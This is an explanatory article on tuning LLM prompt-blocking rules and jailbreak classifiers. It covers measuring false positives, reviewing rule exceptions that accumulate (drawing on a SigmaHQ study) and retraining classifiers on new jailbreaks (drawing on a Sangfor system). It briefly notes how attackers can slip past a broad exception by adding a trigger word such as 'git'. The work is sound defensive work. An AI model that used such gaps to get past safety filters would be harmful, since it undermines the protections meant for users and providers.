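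A sample of all blocks comes mostly from the rules that block the most prompts. To check the other rules too, the provider can review a fixed number of blocks per rule. It can then estimate how many benign prompts are blocked each day by multiplying each rule's share of benign blocks by its daily number of blocks and adding up the results. A prompt that matches several rules should count only once.

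Cisco selects flagged prompts and near misses for review according to their risk, novelty and possible effect on customers. This is a good way to find problems, but the share of benign prompts in such a sample doesn't estimate the live rate. To estimate that rate, the provider would have to know each prompt's chance of selection and weight its result accordingly.

Match counts are useful even if a customer doesn't allow anyone to read its prompts. Suppose a rule that usually matches about 40 prompts a day matches 400. If 370 come from one established customer and are the same length, the rule has probably started to match a template. If they come from many new accounts, an attack is more likely. Counts can't confirm either explanation, but they help narrow down what to investigate.

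Automatic alarms on these counts can produce many false positives. With 50 rules and 1,000 customers, one daily count per rule per customer makes 50,000 counts. If each has a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm at random, staff will get about 50 false alarms a day. The provider can make the alarms less sensitive for individual customers and keep them sensitive for each rule's total.

Finally, the provider should repeat the pooled test on fresh traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal computations, recommends reporting the actual false-positive rate on benign traffic like the deployed service's. It also recommends calibrating detectors on realistic user traffic and treats the calibration data as part of a detector's security configuration.

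### When a safe rule becomes too broad

A rule's false-positive rate can rise when the mix of traffic changes, even if nobody edits the rule. The rule in the earlier gate example wrongly matched 6% of security prompts, but its estimated live rate was only about 0.05% because security made up 0.5% of traffic. If the provider signs up several security companies and security's share rises to 5% while programming's stays the same, the live rate rises to about 0.32%. The provider can predict this increase from the new traffic mix without running the rule again.

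The rate can also rise within a group. If a popular film called *Override* comes out, a rule that looks for "override" will start matching everyday prompts about the film. The old test set won't show this increase because the provider collected its prompts before people were asking about the film, so the provider needs recent prompts to detect it.

An increase like this may not need a permanent change to the rule, because interest in the film will fade and a security company may leave. A provider that adds an exception for either should record why, so that someone can later check whether the reason still holds.

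### Exceptions that nobody removes

One objection to repairing false positives is that each exception leaves a gap for attackers, and the gaps accumulate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) provides evidence from SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that search computer logs for signs of attack. These rules alert an analyst and don't block anything, but the people who write them are also under pressure to reduce false positives. They often do so by adding an exclusion, which tells the rule to ignore a particular program or user.

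Dhananjeyan and Kumaran wrote a program that compared successive versions of each rule across 8,234 revisions over nine years. It counted a revision as a narrowing if the rule's exclusions grew and the rule gained no new conditions describing what to look for. Dhananjeyan checked a sample of the detected narrowings by hand and confirmed 48 of the 58 that could be judged.

Rule authors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended with more exclusions than they started with and 37 ended with fewer.

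A long-lived exclusion may still be needed, for example because a backup program that set off false alarms three years ago is still in use. The study doesn't examine any company's systems to find out. However, nobody seems to have given priority to the most important exclusions, those on rules that were the only ones covering an attack technique. These lasted about as long as the others, although there were only 71 of them, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

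Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that people review a rule when it raises an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would prompt a review. About three quarters of the removals happened within a year, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Some exclusions that were meant to be temporary stay in place for years. One rule detects programs that load a file used to manage Windows backup copies, as ransomware often does before encrypting a disk. In October 2022, an exclusion was added for everything in the "Program Files" folder, with a comment that users should replace it with exclusions for the specific programs they run. The original exclusion was still in the rule three and a half years later.

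Many exclusions are also easy to exploit. A program with no special privileges can imitate 64% of the file names and locations they list. Exceptions in prompt rules are often even easier to exploit, because attackers write the whole prompt. If a rule ignores prompts that mention git, an attacker who discovers this can add the word. An exception for a particular customer's account is safer, since the attacker would need access to that account.

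The provider can reduce this risk by escalating the exempted prompts instead of passing them. The rule still blocks prompts that contain the attack phrase, except that the slower classifier decides on those that also mention git. The customer's harmless prompts usually get through after a short delay, and an attacker's prompt that adds "git" is still checked by the classifier. The slower classifier needs enough capacity for the escalated prompts, so a template that makes up a large share of traffic may need a narrower exception that passes only its exact text.

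Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also propose giving exceptions an expiry or review date, so that keeping one requires a decision. Before that date, the provider can run the rule without the exception in shadow mode, which records the matches that the exception normally hides. If harmless prompts still match, the provider renews the exception. If attacks match, the provider narrows it, and if nothing matches, the provider deletes it. An exception shouldn't turn into a block when it expires, because a customer's unchanged template could suddenly stop working. It is safer to escalate the prompts until somebody has reviewed the exception.

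A provider with many exceptions has to choose which to review first. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran would start with exclusions that are both broad and easy for an attacker to meet, which make up 12% of the file names and locations in their data. For prompt rules, the equivalent would be exceptions that apply to every customer and depend on one common word.

### Retraining a classifier on its own failures

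Ming, Chen and colleagues argue in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) that accumulating rules is the wrong way to adapt, because an attack in a new form matches none of them. They describe a production system at Sangfor, a security company, that instead retrains a small classifier after each new kind of failure. They didn't test this argument directly, since they didn't compare their system with any that relies on accumulated rules. The argument also applies mainly to attacks that nobody has seen yet. Once analysts have an example, they can write a rule that stops copies of it while the classifier is retrained.

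Sangfor finds new jailbreak techniques through customer feedback, its own attack tests, research papers and security forums. It learns about new harmful subjects mainly from customers. A bank, for example, might report that the classifier lets through requests for help with gambling.

A program also looks for unfamiliar subjects in live traffic. It converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures its average distance from the ten most similar training examples. It groups the most unusual conversations and reports any group of at least 30. Staff decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise. A provider that uses rules could do the same to find subjects missing from its benign test set.

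Retraining starts only after a person has confirmed the failure. Ming and colleagues keep this step partly to make it harder for attackers to corrupt the training data through the traffic they send. Confirming a failure and preparing the evidence takes about two hours of staff time.

Language models then generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them benign. For a new jailbreak technique, most of the benign examples are ordinary requests rewritten in the same style, which trains the classifier not to treat the style alone as harmful. For a new harmful subject, most are legitimate requests on that subject, such as how a bank can detect illegal money flows. The deployed classifier then grades the examples, and the system keeps all those the classifier gets wrong or grades with low confidence, plus some of the easier ones.

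Ming and colleagues report false-positive rates for two of the six threats they study in detail. "Before" is the original classifier, and "after" is the version retrained for that threat.

| Threat | Attacks caught before | Attacks caught after | Benign cases flagged before | Benign cases flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

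The original classifier missed most of the gambling requests and blocked most of the harmless role-play. Retraining largely fixed both problems. But the benign cases include production traffic that Sangfor's classifier had wrongly flagged, so the false-positive rates before retraining are much higher than they would be for ordinary users. The paper doesn't give a false-positive rate for all live traffic. Between the original classifier and the latest version, F1 rose slightly on five of six public safety benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on the other. This suggests that retraining did no general harm, but F1 can stay level or rise despite more false positives if the classifier also catches more attacks.

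The release criteria have the same weakness. A new version can go live if its F1 is at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than five points on any earlier one. On a test with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, a classifier that catches every attack can wrongly flag 10% of the benign prompts and still score 95. A provider that adopts this method should also set a separate false-positive limit for each group of users.

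Each round takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the manual process it replaced. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language for which its models generate poor training data, and staff took over.

Retraining the classifier can make some rules unnecessary. When analysts write a rule against a new attack, they can set its expiry date for shortly after they expect the retrained classifier. On that date, they test the classifier on stored versions of the attack with the rule switched off. If it catches them, the provider returns the rule to shadow mode for a few weeks, then deletes it and all its exceptions. If the classifier still misses the attack, as in the language where Sangfor's system failed, the provider renews the rule with a new expiry date.
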